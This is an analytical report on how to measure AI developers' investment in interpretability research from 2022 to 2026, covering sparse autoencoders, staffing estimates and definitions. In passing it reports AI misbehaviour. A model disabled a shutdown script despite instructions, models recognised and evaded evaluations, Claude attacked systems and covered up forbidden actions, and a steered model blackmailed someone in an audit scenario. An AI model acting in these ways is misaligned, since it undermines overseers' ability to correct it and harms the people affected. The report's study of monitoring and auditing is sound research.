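# Measuring AI Developers' Investment in Interpretability Research, 2022–2026

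## What interpretability research is and what investing in it means

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Large language models, like most modern AI systems, are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. An automatic training process determines their settings, which often number in the billions. Engineers design the training but do not write the procedure that the trained network follows, and for the most part they do not know what that procedure is. Testing a model from outside shows how it responds to the questions someone thought to ask. Interpretability researchers examine the numbers a model computes between input and output, hoping to learn why it gave a particular answer and what it might do in untested situations.

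Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) counts a network as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or do something else useful with it, such as control it more precisely. The field is still far from meeting that test. Much of its best-known work comes from the companies that build the largest models, but outsiders have little evidence of whether those companies invested more or less in it between 2022 and 2026.

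### From activations to features

As a language model reads a text, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into lists of numbers, called activations, which it passes from layer to layer. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), for example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tried to make sense of these numbers in a deliberately small model. It had a single layer with 512 neurons, so each token produced 512 activations.

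Researchers can't explain the model by working out what each neuron stands for, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in this model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends to a server) and Korean text. This is probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and stores each concept as a pattern spread over many of them, which researchers call superposition. Superposition works because only a few of the concepts appear in any one piece of text, so the patterns seldom interfere with each other.

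A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It is a second, small network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder takes the 512 activations and computes a strength for each of a larger number of features (4,096 in the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely), setting any negative strength to zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original 512 numbers from those strengths alone:

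$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **x** is the list of activations, *f<sub>i</sub>*(**x**) is the strength of feature *i*, **d**<sub>*i*</sub> is that feature's direction (a fixed pattern across the 512 neurons), and **b** is a constant offset.

Training reduces both the squared error of the rebuilt list and the sum of the feature strengths. Penalizing that sum pushes nearly all the strengths to zero on any given token. The penalty is needed because 4,096 features can reproduce 512 numbers in endlessly many ways. With it, and with 8 billion samples of activations to learn from, the autoencoder settles on features that each account for some recurring pattern. The whole set of features is the dictionary. Training does not specify what the features should mean, so researchers work that out afterwards by reading the texts on which each one is active.

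One of the 4,096 features tracked Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters, so the feature played a part in the computation. No single neuron tracked Arabic script in the same way. Only one of the 512 neurons had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and only one of those 20 was Arabic. The team also trained a second model from a different random starting point, and it contained a very similar feature.

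Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that they picked cases like this because they are easy to check. A computer can recognise an alphabet but would struggle to recognise "text about fantasy games". Evidence beyond the hand-picked cases comes from a blind comparison, which Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* summarises for lay readers. A human judge who was not told which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret.

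In May 2024 Anthropic reported that the method had worked on a commercial product, Claude 3 Sonnet, and had yielded millions of features from the model's middle layer. One was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and on a picture of it. When researchers turned that feature up artificially and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. (The public could try the altered model for 24 hours, in the demonstration that Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes.)

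Some researchers study a model's internals with probes instead of dictionaries. The researcher first picks one property, such as deception, then collects activations from examples with and without it and trains a simple classifier to tell the two apart. This is a far smaller job than building a dictionary of millions of features, though both can be called interpretability.

### The developers and their teams

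The developers that matter most here are Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (maker of Gemini), Meta (owner of Facebook), and xAI (founded by Elon Musk). Anthropic, OpenAI, and Google DeepMind have well-known interpretability teams.

Their history starts largely with one researcher, Chris Olah. According to *Who is Chris Olah?* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Olah joined Google Brain, a Google research group, in 2015 and led OpenAI's interpretability team from 2018 to 2020. The team's Circuits project looked for structured patterns of neurons that people could understand, at that time in models that process images. In 2020 Olah left OpenAI with a group that included Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and together they founded Anthropic. They continued the research there, and the publication list of Anthropic's interpretability team, which begins in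 December 2021, refers back to the original Circuits articles of 2020 and 2021. OpenAI's later interpretability work developed within its Alignment team. In *William S's Shortform*, William Saunders recalled turning a colleague's idea into a method for having a language model explain features, then managing a small group that built an open-source debugging tool, before resigning in February 2024. In November 2025 another OpenAI team published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Google Brain became part of Google DeepMind in 2023. Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team there, according to *Neel Nanda*, a profile by the research training programme MATS.

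Researchers have continued to move between developers since. Jeff Wu co-wrote OpenAI's main interpretability paper of 2023, and by January 2025 Sharkey and colleagues listed Wu under Anthropic. Such a move shifts one person from OpenAI's count to Anthropic's without changing the total amount of interpretability research.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei called on Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field and set Anthropic the goal of developing methods that reliably detect most model problems by 2027. By September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* was reporting that every frontier lab had a team working out what its own AI was doing. That claim would be true whether each team had three people or a hundred, so it doesn't show how much the labs were investing.

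### What investment would mean

Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it had made a "significant investment" in interpretability since its founding, but it gave no figure. A figure would have to cover four things over a year: staff time, money, computing power, and researchers' access to the company's models.

Staff time alone can be a badly misleading measure of investment, because some interpretability research also needs a lot of computing power. Sharkey and colleagues explain that the usual approach needs a separate network for every layer a researcher wants to interpret, and that this network typically has more parameters (adjustable settings) than the layer itself. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he suspected that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. By Anthropic's account, finding all of a model's features with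 2024 methods would have taken vastly more computation than training the model did. Two teams of twenty people may therefore represent very different investments if only one can run jobs on thousands of chips.

Model access is harder to quantify. Researchers can record a model's activations only if they can run it with its internals exposed. A team that can study the company's newest model before release has access that outsiders cannot buy. Headcount overstates the resources of a team limited to small or old models.

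Official statisticians faced a similar problem when governments wanted to know how much research and development (R&D) their countries did. They follow the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the seventh edition of a guide that grew out of a 1963 meeting in Frascati, Italy. (The OECD is an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries.) The manual's basic approach is to find out from the organisations that do the research how much they spend on it and how many people do it.

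Research staff can be measured by headcount or by full-time equivalent (FTE). Headcount is the number of people who contribute. A person's FTE is the hours they actually spend on research divided by the hours of a normal full-time job over the same period. A full-time employee who spends 30% of the year on research is 0.3 FTE. Someone who works 40% of a full-time schedule, spends 60% of that time on research and is employed for half the year is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12 FTE. No one counts as more than 1 FTE, however many hours they work, and both measures generally exclude people below 0.1 FTE (about 20 working days a year).

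Headcount and full-time equivalents (FTE) are both used because each corrects the other. Suppose ten engineers on a model-training team each spend 30% of their time on interpretability. Counting only people whose main job is interpretability leaves out all ten, while counting everyone involved includes them as ten researchers. In FTE they are three, which is the fairest answer. The OECD also counts an accountant who works for one research team, but not the general accounting department. This rule works well for interpretability too. The team's total should include an engineer who maintains its tools, but not the people who run the whole company's computers.

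The source of the data, however, does not carry over. Statistical offices use surveys, which are compulsory in some countries, and sort research into fields as broad as "engineering and technology", so the results would not isolate interpretability. Company accounts do not solve this problem, since the OECD warns that the R&D figures in financial reports generally follow different definitions and are not comparable with survey data.

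### Inputs, outputs and use

That leaves indirect evidence. Input measures count the people, money and computing power a developer devotes to interpretability research. Output measures count what it publishes or releases, such as papers, dictionaries and software tools. Use measures count what it applies to its own models, and the main public record of that is the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and risks. Only inputs are investment in the strict sense. Outputs and use serve as proxies because they are easier to see from outside, but they can fail to reflect inputs for several reasons.

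The most obvious gap is between doing research and publishing it. A company that keeps results to itself may publish fewer papers even as its team grows. The OECD cautions that research results may take a long time to appear, and may appear somewhere other than where the work was done. A jump in the number of papers one year may therefore reflect hiring two years earlier.

Published items also differ greatly in size, so counting them gives large and small pieces of work equal weight. The list kept by Anthropic's team has one entry for the March 2025 study of the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku and one for a short November 2025 update on a single topic.

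Automation also weakens the link between staff and output. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write descriptions of what individual neurons respond to, a job people would otherwise do by hand. Leike, Wu and colleagues called the procedure "quite compute intensive" in OpenAI's announcement of the work, published under the same title. A team that works this way can produce more with the same number of people, and part of its investment shifts from salaries to computing, which a headcount does not measure.

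Developers also don't always use the methods they publish. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports finding circuits simple enough to draw on a whiteboard in models trained so that most of their internal connections are zero. The paper calls it unlikely that anyone will ever build a frontier model directly this way, because such models are so expensive to train and run. OpenAI still spent resources on this research, and a count of interpretability tests in system cards would very probably miss it.

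Conversely, a developer can make heavy use of interpretability on a modest budget. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested), where simple activation steering (pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction to change what it does) had proved more effective than complex methods. Nanda took this as a reason to move the Google DeepMind team towards practical problems. It also matters for measuring investment, because a developer that switches to cheaper techniques can report more interpretability in its system cards without spending more.

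Comparing different kinds of measures helps in interpreting them. If a company publishes fewer papers while its interpretability team grows, it has more likely become secretive or changed direction than cut its investment. But secrecy can lower all the public measures at once, since a company that stops publishing may also stop naming its staff and describing its tests. Agreement among the measures is therefore good evidence only if the company is open about its work.

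### Level and share

Even with perfect data, "investment" could still mean either the level, which is the absolute amount of interpretability work, or the share, which is that amount as a fraction of all the developer's research or staff. National statistics report both. The OECD's main indicator is a country's total R&D spending, which it also expresses as a ratio to GDP. For a single organisation, the OECD divides the number of full-time-equivalent (FTE) research staff by the organisation's total staff.

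In a fast-growing company, the number of people working on interpretability can rise while their share of the workforce falls. For example, a hypothetical developer might have 300 employees, 15 of whom (5%) work full time on interpretability, and a few years later have 4,000 employees, 60 of whom (1.5%) do.

| | Early year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability staff (FTE) | 15 | 60 | 4 times as many |
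| All staff | 300 | 4,000 | 13.3 times as many |
| Interpretability as a share of all staff | 5% | 1.5% | down |
| Research staff | 150 | 500 | 3.3 times as many |
| Interpretability as a share of research staff | 10% | 12% | up |

Whether interpretability rose or shrank at this company depends on the measure, so two observers could disagree while using the same correct figures. The number of people working on it quadrupled, but their share of all staff fell from 5% to 1.5%. To keep the share at 5%, the company would have needed 200 people on the work.

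The last two rows also show that a share can't be interpreted without knowing what it is a share of. Most of the invented company's new employees might work in sales, support and operations, and growth in sales staff is weak evidence of how the company ranks its research. When only researchers are counted, interpretability's share increased.

The level is the better guide to how much knowledge the work is likely to produce, because sixty people will normally find out more than fifteen, whatever the rest of the company is doing. The share is more informative about priorities. Neither figure fully addresses Amodei's worry that models might become very powerful before anyone could understand them, because a team could quadruple, and even keep its share, and still fall further behind the systems it studies.

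Even a share that looks straightforward can be far from the one a reader wants. For example, in November 2026 Anthropic's research pages listed 35 posts under interpretability, 50 under alignment, 38 under the team that stress-tests models for dangerous capabilities, and 108 under four other headings. If no post appears twice, interpretability accounts for 35 of 231 posts, or about 15%. That figure counts long studies and short notes equally and covers posts accumulated over several years, so it could stay at 15% while the team's share of Anthropic's staff or computing power doubled or halved.

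## Which work counts as interpretability

The 35 interpretability posts in that tally are the ones Anthropic put under that heading. Someone else sorting the same 231 posts would probably get a different number, because a lot of recent research uses a model's internals without explaining much, or explains a model's behaviour without looking inside it. The choice of definition matters more because Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had changed what it works on, and Anthropic's team did the same a year later. Any trend across those years therefore depends on what the person counting includes as interpretability.

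Google DeepMind's December 2025 announcement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, has an appendix that helps define which work counts as interpretability. It sorts research by whether the researcher uses the model's internals, meaning its activations and its weights (the settings that training determines), and whether the aim is to understand or explain what the model does. The team calls work that meets both criteria mechanistic interpretability. Work that uses internals for some other purpose, such as steering, goes under "model internals", a label the team admits is sloppy. Work that aims to understand or explain behaviour without using internals is "black-box interpretability", and everything else is standard machine learning.

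A wide count includes all work that uses a model's internals, whatever the purpose. A narrow count includes only work that tries to reverse-engineer the computation, by breaking activations into components or tracing how those components produce an answer. The narrow count is stricter than Google DeepMind's definition of mechanistic interpretability, which covers any use of internals to explain behaviour.

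Even under the strict definition, it is unclear whether sparse autoencoders count. The Google DeepMind team thinks that they leave too much error to qualify as reverse-engineering, and that in any case they show what a model represents, not how it computes. But excluding them would also exclude *Towards Monosemanticity* and most of the work that followed from it. It seems better to judge work by its aim and include them.

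### Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping to find a way to interpret any activation. At first it measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct the activations using few features. The scores improved, but the team could not tell what the improvement meant, because perfect reconstruction was never likely and nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful.

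The team learned more once it switched to measurable tasks, which it calls proxy tasks, that stand in for a safety goal nobody can test yet. For instance, it had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model, though they did well at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as an internal signal for whether the model knows facts about the person or place in a question. The team gave autoencoders lower priority because Google DeepMind judged them not useful enough "to justify the field's levels of investment".

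Its other reasons were broader. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts can compensate, which makes the results harder to interpret. Models now also reason at length and call outside tools, so the process to reverse-engineer is much more complicated. Meanwhile, models had started to behave in ways worth investigating. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, had been a theoretical worry for years, but there was very little of it to study until 2025. Then Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests because it was good at recognising them. When Lindsey's group at Anthropic subtracted a direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method.

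The team dropped complete reverse-engineering as its goal. It no longer treats toy models and very small language models as good default subjects, and wants a stronger reason to study one. It also widened its scope from "mechanistic AND interpretability" to "mechanistic OR interpretability". The wider scope includes monitoring and steering with a model's internals, as well as methods that don't use internals, such as reading a model's written reasoning or making it continue an answer that begins with words like "My secret is". The team tries simple methods before complicated ones. It spends about two weeks on open-ended exploration before looking for a task that can confirm what it found.

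The team also asks whether all this is really mechanistic interpretability. It says no, but considers the semantics unimportant and doesn't much mind what the team is called. That is sensible for people choosing their next project, but it makes investment harder to measure from outside, because the easiest way was to count whatever the mechanistic interpretability team did.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

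On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described a change in its own priorities (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had historically aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully, by breaking the network into components and describing how they interact. Over the previous year, its priorities had "shifted substantially" towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

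One reason to study models' activations is that outside checks may be getting weaker. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning silently, checking it requires looking at the activations. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey reports that the team has put significant effort into these investigations.

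Google DeepMind's team added reading models' written reasoning to its scope in 2025, having found that it took few resources and was surprisingly informative. Anthropic's team in 2026 treats it as a black-box method whose decline makes interpretability more urgent. These views are compatible, and Nanda had already called written reasoning convenient but "very fragile" in an interview that the podcaster Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2025. But an analyst who adopted each team's own boundary would count the same activity as interpretability at one company and as the alternative to it at the other.

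Anthropic continued its narrow work during the shift and published results in *Circuits Updates*, a series of short notes from the team. In May, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) published a better way to tell what a dictionary feature does. In June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) introduced a new variety of sparse autoencoder. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The team asks readers to treat these notes like remarks at a lab meeting, so they show that the work continued but give little evidence of how many people were doing it.

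### Hard cases

The table applies the narrow count, the wide count and Google DeepMind's "OR" scope to four kinds of work that are difficult to place.

| Work | Narrow count | Wide count | "OR" scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe that monitors a model in use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reading a model's written reasoning | No | No | Yes |
| A model trained to describe activations in words | No | Yes | Yes |
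| An audit that uses features for one step | The feature step | Every step that uses internals | The whole audit |

A company might run a probe on every conversation to catch attempts at misuse. Building and testing the probe belongs in the wide count because the probe reads activations, but not in the narrow count because it produces a score without an explanation. A study of what the probe responds to could qualify for the narrow count. Neither count should grow with the number of conversations checked, since a running probe may check millions of them with hardly anyone involved.

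The rules give their oddest result for written reasoning. Google DeepMind's researchers found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when working through a list of maths problems, would sometimes disable a script that was about to shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. They wanted to know whether this indicated something like self-preservation. Methods that use internals took a lot of resources to apply to such a large model, so the researchers began by reading its reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused the model. They changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, and ended the project after the model complied every time.

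Here, interpretability researchers explained a model's behaviour and confirmed the explanation with an experiment. Neither count includes this work, because nobody examined the model's activations. Both counts would have included it if the same researchers had reached the same answer with a dictionary of features, at far greater cost. The exclusion is still worth keeping, because almost anyone who works with a reasoning model reads what it writes, and a count of all that reading would soon include much of ordinary AI development.

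Models that put activations into words are harder to classify. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study together. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description, with the goal of matching the original. The method works like a sparse autoencoder, but with a passage of English in place of the list of features. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

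Training a second network to describe a model's activations clearly belongs in a wide count. Google DeepMind's definition of mechanistic interpretability would accept it too, since its purpose is understanding. On the strict reading, it stays out of the narrow count because the second network is as opaque as the first, and its descriptions report what an activation contains without tracing how the model computed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also point out that nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithful descriptions, which is presumably why they checked their audit findings with independent methods.

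Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about their own activations, are classified the same way. They also show that where a company publishes research is a poor guide to whether it counts as interpretability. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a copy of the interpretability team's publication feed, lists the December 2025 post on activation oracles as a cross-post from Anthropic's alignment blog, so a count that combined the two sites could include it twice.

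Audits mix several kinds of work. Goel and colleagues describe an audit that had found several features related to desperation, and the auditors wanted to know which of them could drive bad behaviour. They used a staged scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it faces shutdown and could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. The auditors looked at which later features each candidate feeds into. Only one fed into features that suggested feeling and acting on desperation, while the rest fed into features about merely discussing it. Turning up that one feature made the model blackmail the person, and turning up the others had no effect.

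Tracing those connections is clearly narrow work, but the rest of an audit may consist of talking with the model and reading transcripts. Someone counting staff time can include the hours spent on the feature step and leave out the others. Finished documents are much harder to count, because a very long report may contain one paragraph of feature analysis. The heading a document is filed under isn't a reliable guide either. Anthropic files its assessment of the 2026 cybersecurity incidents on its *Alignment* page, though Lindsey names that investigation among those the interpretability team invested in. None of that effort appears in the 35 posts.

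### One team, three trends

Suppose a developer has a team of 20 full-time researchers in both an early and a later year. In the early year, 14 reverse-engineer models, one works on probes, and five study behaviour by reading the models' answers and written reasoning. Then the models begin to reason without writing it out, and the developer wants monitors that read activations.

| | Early year (FTE) | Later year (FTE) | Change |
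|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering | 14 | 6 | −57% |
| Other work with internals | 1 | 12 | 12 times as much |
| Reading answers and written reasoning | 5 | 2 | −60% |
| Narrow count | 14 | 6 | −57% |
| Wide count | 15 | 18 | +20% |
| "OR" scope | 20 | 20 | none |

This company paid the same 20 people throughout, yet one analyst could report that its interpretability research had collapsed and another that it had grown by a fifth.

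The wide count rises here only because researchers moved from reading text to reading activations, as one would expect from Lindsey's account of weakening outside checks. A change more like Google DeepMind's could lower the count. If the later team had six people on reverse-engineering, five on other work with internals and nine reading transcripts, the wide count would fall from 15 to 11.

Researchers trained probes long before 2025, often without calling the work interpretability. An analyst who uses the wide definition for 2026 but takes the 2022 figures from an old list of interpretability papers will therefore find an increase even if nobody changed what they were doing. To avoid this, the analyst has to apply the wide definition to the early years as well, which means looking for work under other headings.

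### Retreat or reallocation

Google DeepMind's team asked of its own new approach, "Aren't You Just Giving Up?", and answered, "Maybe?" It conceded that, in a strictly technical sense, it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering. But its actual goal was for artificial general intelligence to go well, and it thought the new approach served that goal better. It also thought ambitious reverse-engineering should continue somewhere in the field, as one bet among several.

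A reader commenting under the post objected that this kind of planning steers people away from important science. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and would have done worse had they considered only plans that might prove useful within ten years. The team had already agreed that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs, and had reported some internal disagreement about how much of it to do. But it argued that most people in the field already prefer curiosity-driven work, so the next researcher to choose a project would probably do more good on a practical problem.

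The new standard might also gradually discourage research aimed at understanding. If a method that uses internals has to beat simple alternatives on a task, then work that teaches people something about the model but doesn't beat those alternatives will look like failure. The team replies that a task can itself test understanding, which is a good answer in principle. In one such exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to discover it. But Google DeepMind acknowledges that the exercise was flawed because the investigators had access to data that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so a clever text search could reveal the goal.

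The pivot could also have come too early. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its evidence for superposition. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image-recognition model. Cammarata blames flaws in the model's design and weak research tools. With later design improvements, and the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata extends the claim to most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He offers all this as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, Google DeepMind was right to put less into sparse autoencoders but was too pessimistic about what their failures implied, since those failures would reveal little about whether studying neurons directly could work.

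All of these arguments are about whether the teams chose well, not whether they cut their investment. A team can abandon a goal without losing any people or chips. The timing doesn't settle whether investment fell. Wiblin reports that by July 2025 Nanda already thought the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, and that mechanistic interpretability was probably too popular compared with other alignment research. This makes it more likely that the December announcement was sincere and not a cover for budget cuts, but it also means that Nanda, who heads the team, might not have fought very hard against shrinking it.

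Staff and computing figures from before and after the change would be the best evidence of whether it was a reallocation or a retreat. The narrow count falls in both cases, but the total falls only in a retreat. It would also help to know who still does the ambitious work. Two of the three Anthropic notes from 2026, the new autoencoder and the improved readout technique, came out of the company's fellowship programme. If permanent staff had largely left such projects to fellows, that would suggest the company is less committed than the steady flow of notes makes it appear.

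For Anthropic, reallocation is the better guess. The pressures Lindsey describes, including silent reasoning and incident investigations, all increase demand for work with model internals. Google DeepMind's case is less clear, because its researchers may now finish a project without studying internals at all, as they did with the shutdown script. If most of their projects ended that way, the company could keep the whole team and still do much less interpretability by either count.

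## Counting people

Staff figures from before and after the two teams changed direction would be strong evidence of whether either change was a retreat, but developers have published almost none. Anthropic gave one number in 2024, in a recruiting post for engineers. Otherwise, outsiders have to rely on other people's guesses, the names on papers, job advertisements and news of staff moves.

### Anthropic's 18

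In mid-2024, shortly after publishing its work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic stated in the Q&A at the end of *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* that its interpretability team had 18 members. It was trying to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers for the team. If it filled those seven posts and nobody left, the team reached 25.

The 18 probably include people whose work doesn't look much like research. By the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team had to shuffle 100 billion activation records, about 100 terabytes, because an autoencoder trained on data in sequence can learn patterns that come only from the order. In the team's first method, every job read the entire dataset, which took hours and later days, so someone had to write a better one. Members often switch between this kind of engineering and research. An outsider who counted only people with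 "scientist" in their job title would underestimate the team's size.

On the other hand, the 18 leaves out everyone on Anthropic's other teams who helped. Anthropic called the borders between its teams "porous in the best ways" and mentioned especially close work with the Alignment team. By the previous section's definitions, 18 is a reasonable narrow count, and the wide count was higher by an unknown amount.

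A rough upper limit on the team's share of Anthropic's staff is 6%. Akash Pasricha reported in The Information that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 in 2023, and 18 people are 6% of 300. If Anthropic was still hiring in early 2024, the share was below 6% by the middle of that year. There is no team figure for 2023, so it is unknown whether the share had been rising or falling. If the team had grown at the same rate as the company in 2023 and ended the year with 18 people, it would have started the year with about five.

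### Estimates by outsiders

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research and estimates the full-time equivalents (FTE) at each. The total is about 600 FTE, compared with about 300 in the author's earlier estimate for 2022. It includes 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 in Meta's new superintelligence safety group.

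The author told readers who asked that the company numbers came from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, followed by "an intuitive guess". They cover only teams working full time on safety or interpretability. One commenter was surprised by how small the Anthropic and Google DeepMind figures were, and another believed that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. The author agreed that the figures could be too low, since the companies had grown quickly and many other employees might work on safety part-time.

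A bigger problem for this report is that none of the four figures specifically counts interpretability researchers. The dataset assigns each organisation a single category. Anthropic's is interpretability, so all 40 of its people count as interpretability researchers, whatever they work on. Google DeepMind's is miscellaneous safety research, so the interpretability count leaves out Nanda's team. The interpretability category totals 122 FTE, a third of them at Anthropic and none at Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

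Nor can the dataset show whether any company's team grew. The author assumed that every organisation had its present size from the day it was founded, which gives Anthropic 40 safety researchers in 2021 and 40 in 2025. At the start of 2023 that would have been nearly half the company. The author conceded that the assumption inflates the early years. (The 2022 estimate used a more realistic one, in which an organisation starts with one person and grows steadily.)

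The doubling from 300 to 600 therefore compares totals from two different methods. The organisations in the new table that already existed in 2022 now add up to 386 FTE. If that is taken as the 2022 total, the field grew by 56% in three years, to 604. Growth was probably higher, because some of those organisations must have been smaller in 2022 than they are now. Both totals could also be much too low. A commenter pointed out that the author's figures for past years keep rising, apparently because each new search turns up people who had been in the field for years, and suggested that the true current total might be 50–100% higher than reported, or between 900 and 1,200.

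The yearly *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* estimates staff by type of research. Its estimates combine universities, independent researchers and companies, so they don't give any one developer's team size, but they show roughly how the pool of researchers that developers draw on has changed. The table compares the 2024 edition with Arb Research's 2025 edition.

| Type of work, whole field | FTE, 2024 edition | FTE, 2025 edition |
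|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering | 100+ | 100–200 |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar | 10–50 | 50–100 |
| Concept-based interpretability | 10–100 | 50–100 (monitoring only) |
| Causal abstraction | 1–10 | 10–30 |

The estimates rose, which is some evidence of growth, but not strong evidence. The 2024 and 2025 ranges meet at 50 for sparse autoencoders and at 10 for causal abstraction, so both are compatible with no growth. The reviewers also spent about one hour on each entry in 2024 and two in 2025, so they may have found more people because they searched longer. If the number of people working on sparse autoencoders did rise, Google DeepMind was not the reason, since its team was giving that work lower priority by then.

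Adding the ranges together would count some people more than once, because the same names appear in several entries. The 14 interpretability entries for 2025 sum to between 384 and 934 FTE, and the top of that range is well above the 604 that the field growth analysis gives for all of technical AI safety. Nanda is listed in five of the entries. "Pragmatic interpretability" and "Other interpretability" have the same ten names and the same estimate of 30–60. Those ten include Anthropic's chief executive and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom does interpretability research full time.

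The 2024 edition also has a few company entries, giving 10–50 FTE for a general entry on Anthropic's safety work, a question mark for Google DeepMind, and "80" for OpenAI's safety systems group, with a warning that many of the 80 work on preventing bad language and copyright violations. Most of the apparent four-fifths drop in OpenAI's safety research over a year, from that 80 to the 15 in the field growth analysis, must come from leaving out the content filtering. OpenAI did also lose people, and the 2024 edition names 14 who had left.

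Arb Research estimated that in 2025 safety teams made up under 5% of all staff at each of the five large developers it rated, and under 1% at the lowest. Interpretability is only one part of safety research, so its share must have been smaller. If these estimates are roughly right, Anthropic's interpretability share in 2025 was below the 6% ceiling for mid-2024, even if the team had grown a lot since then.

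### Fifty people at Anthropic

LongtermWiki, a reference site on AI risk, puts Anthropic's interpretability team at 50 people in December 2025, but the figure is listed there as having no published source.

The reference page *Technical AI Safety Research* gives the same team 15–25 researchers, which is consistent with Anthropic's own count of 18 and may derive from it. A similar page, *Technical AI Safety*, lists about 50 full-time interpretability positions in 2024, but for the whole field. Someone could easily copy a figure for the whole field into a row about one company. There is no evidence that this happened here, but without a source to check, it can't be ruled out.

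A team of 50 is plausible. It would have had to grow by a factor of 2.8 in about 18 months, and Anthropic as a whole grew by a factor of 3.5 in 2023 alone. But 50 is more than the field growth analysis's estimate of 40 people for all of Anthropic's safety research in 2025, so at least one of the two estimates is wrong. The figure of 50 is a guess, and its repetition on several websites adds no evidence.

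### Names on papers

Another way to estimate a team's size is to count a large paper's authors, excluding anyone who doesn't work for the developer.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 Anthropic paper on the hidden-goal exercise mentioned earlier, is a good test. Its author list, reproduced in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), has 35 names. Jan Leike, Samuel Bowman and Evan Hubinger each ran a different Anthropic safety team at the time, according to Arb Research. Olah led the interpretability team, and Joshua Batson, Emmanuel Ameisen, Trenton Bricken and Jack Lindsey are familiar from its publications. The other 27 could be members of the team, colleagues from elsewhere in Anthropic, or visitors, and the list doesn't show which. Anywhere from five to 32 of the 35 could therefore be interpretability staff.

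Better information on the 27 would narrow that range but still wouldn't give the size of the team. The author list leaves out members who were busy with another project that season and includes people who gave a few days' help, whom the OECD's rules would exclude. The count isn't a safe minimum either, because some of the authors never belonged to the team. It is best read as a rough guide to how many people Anthropic could bring together for one project across teams.

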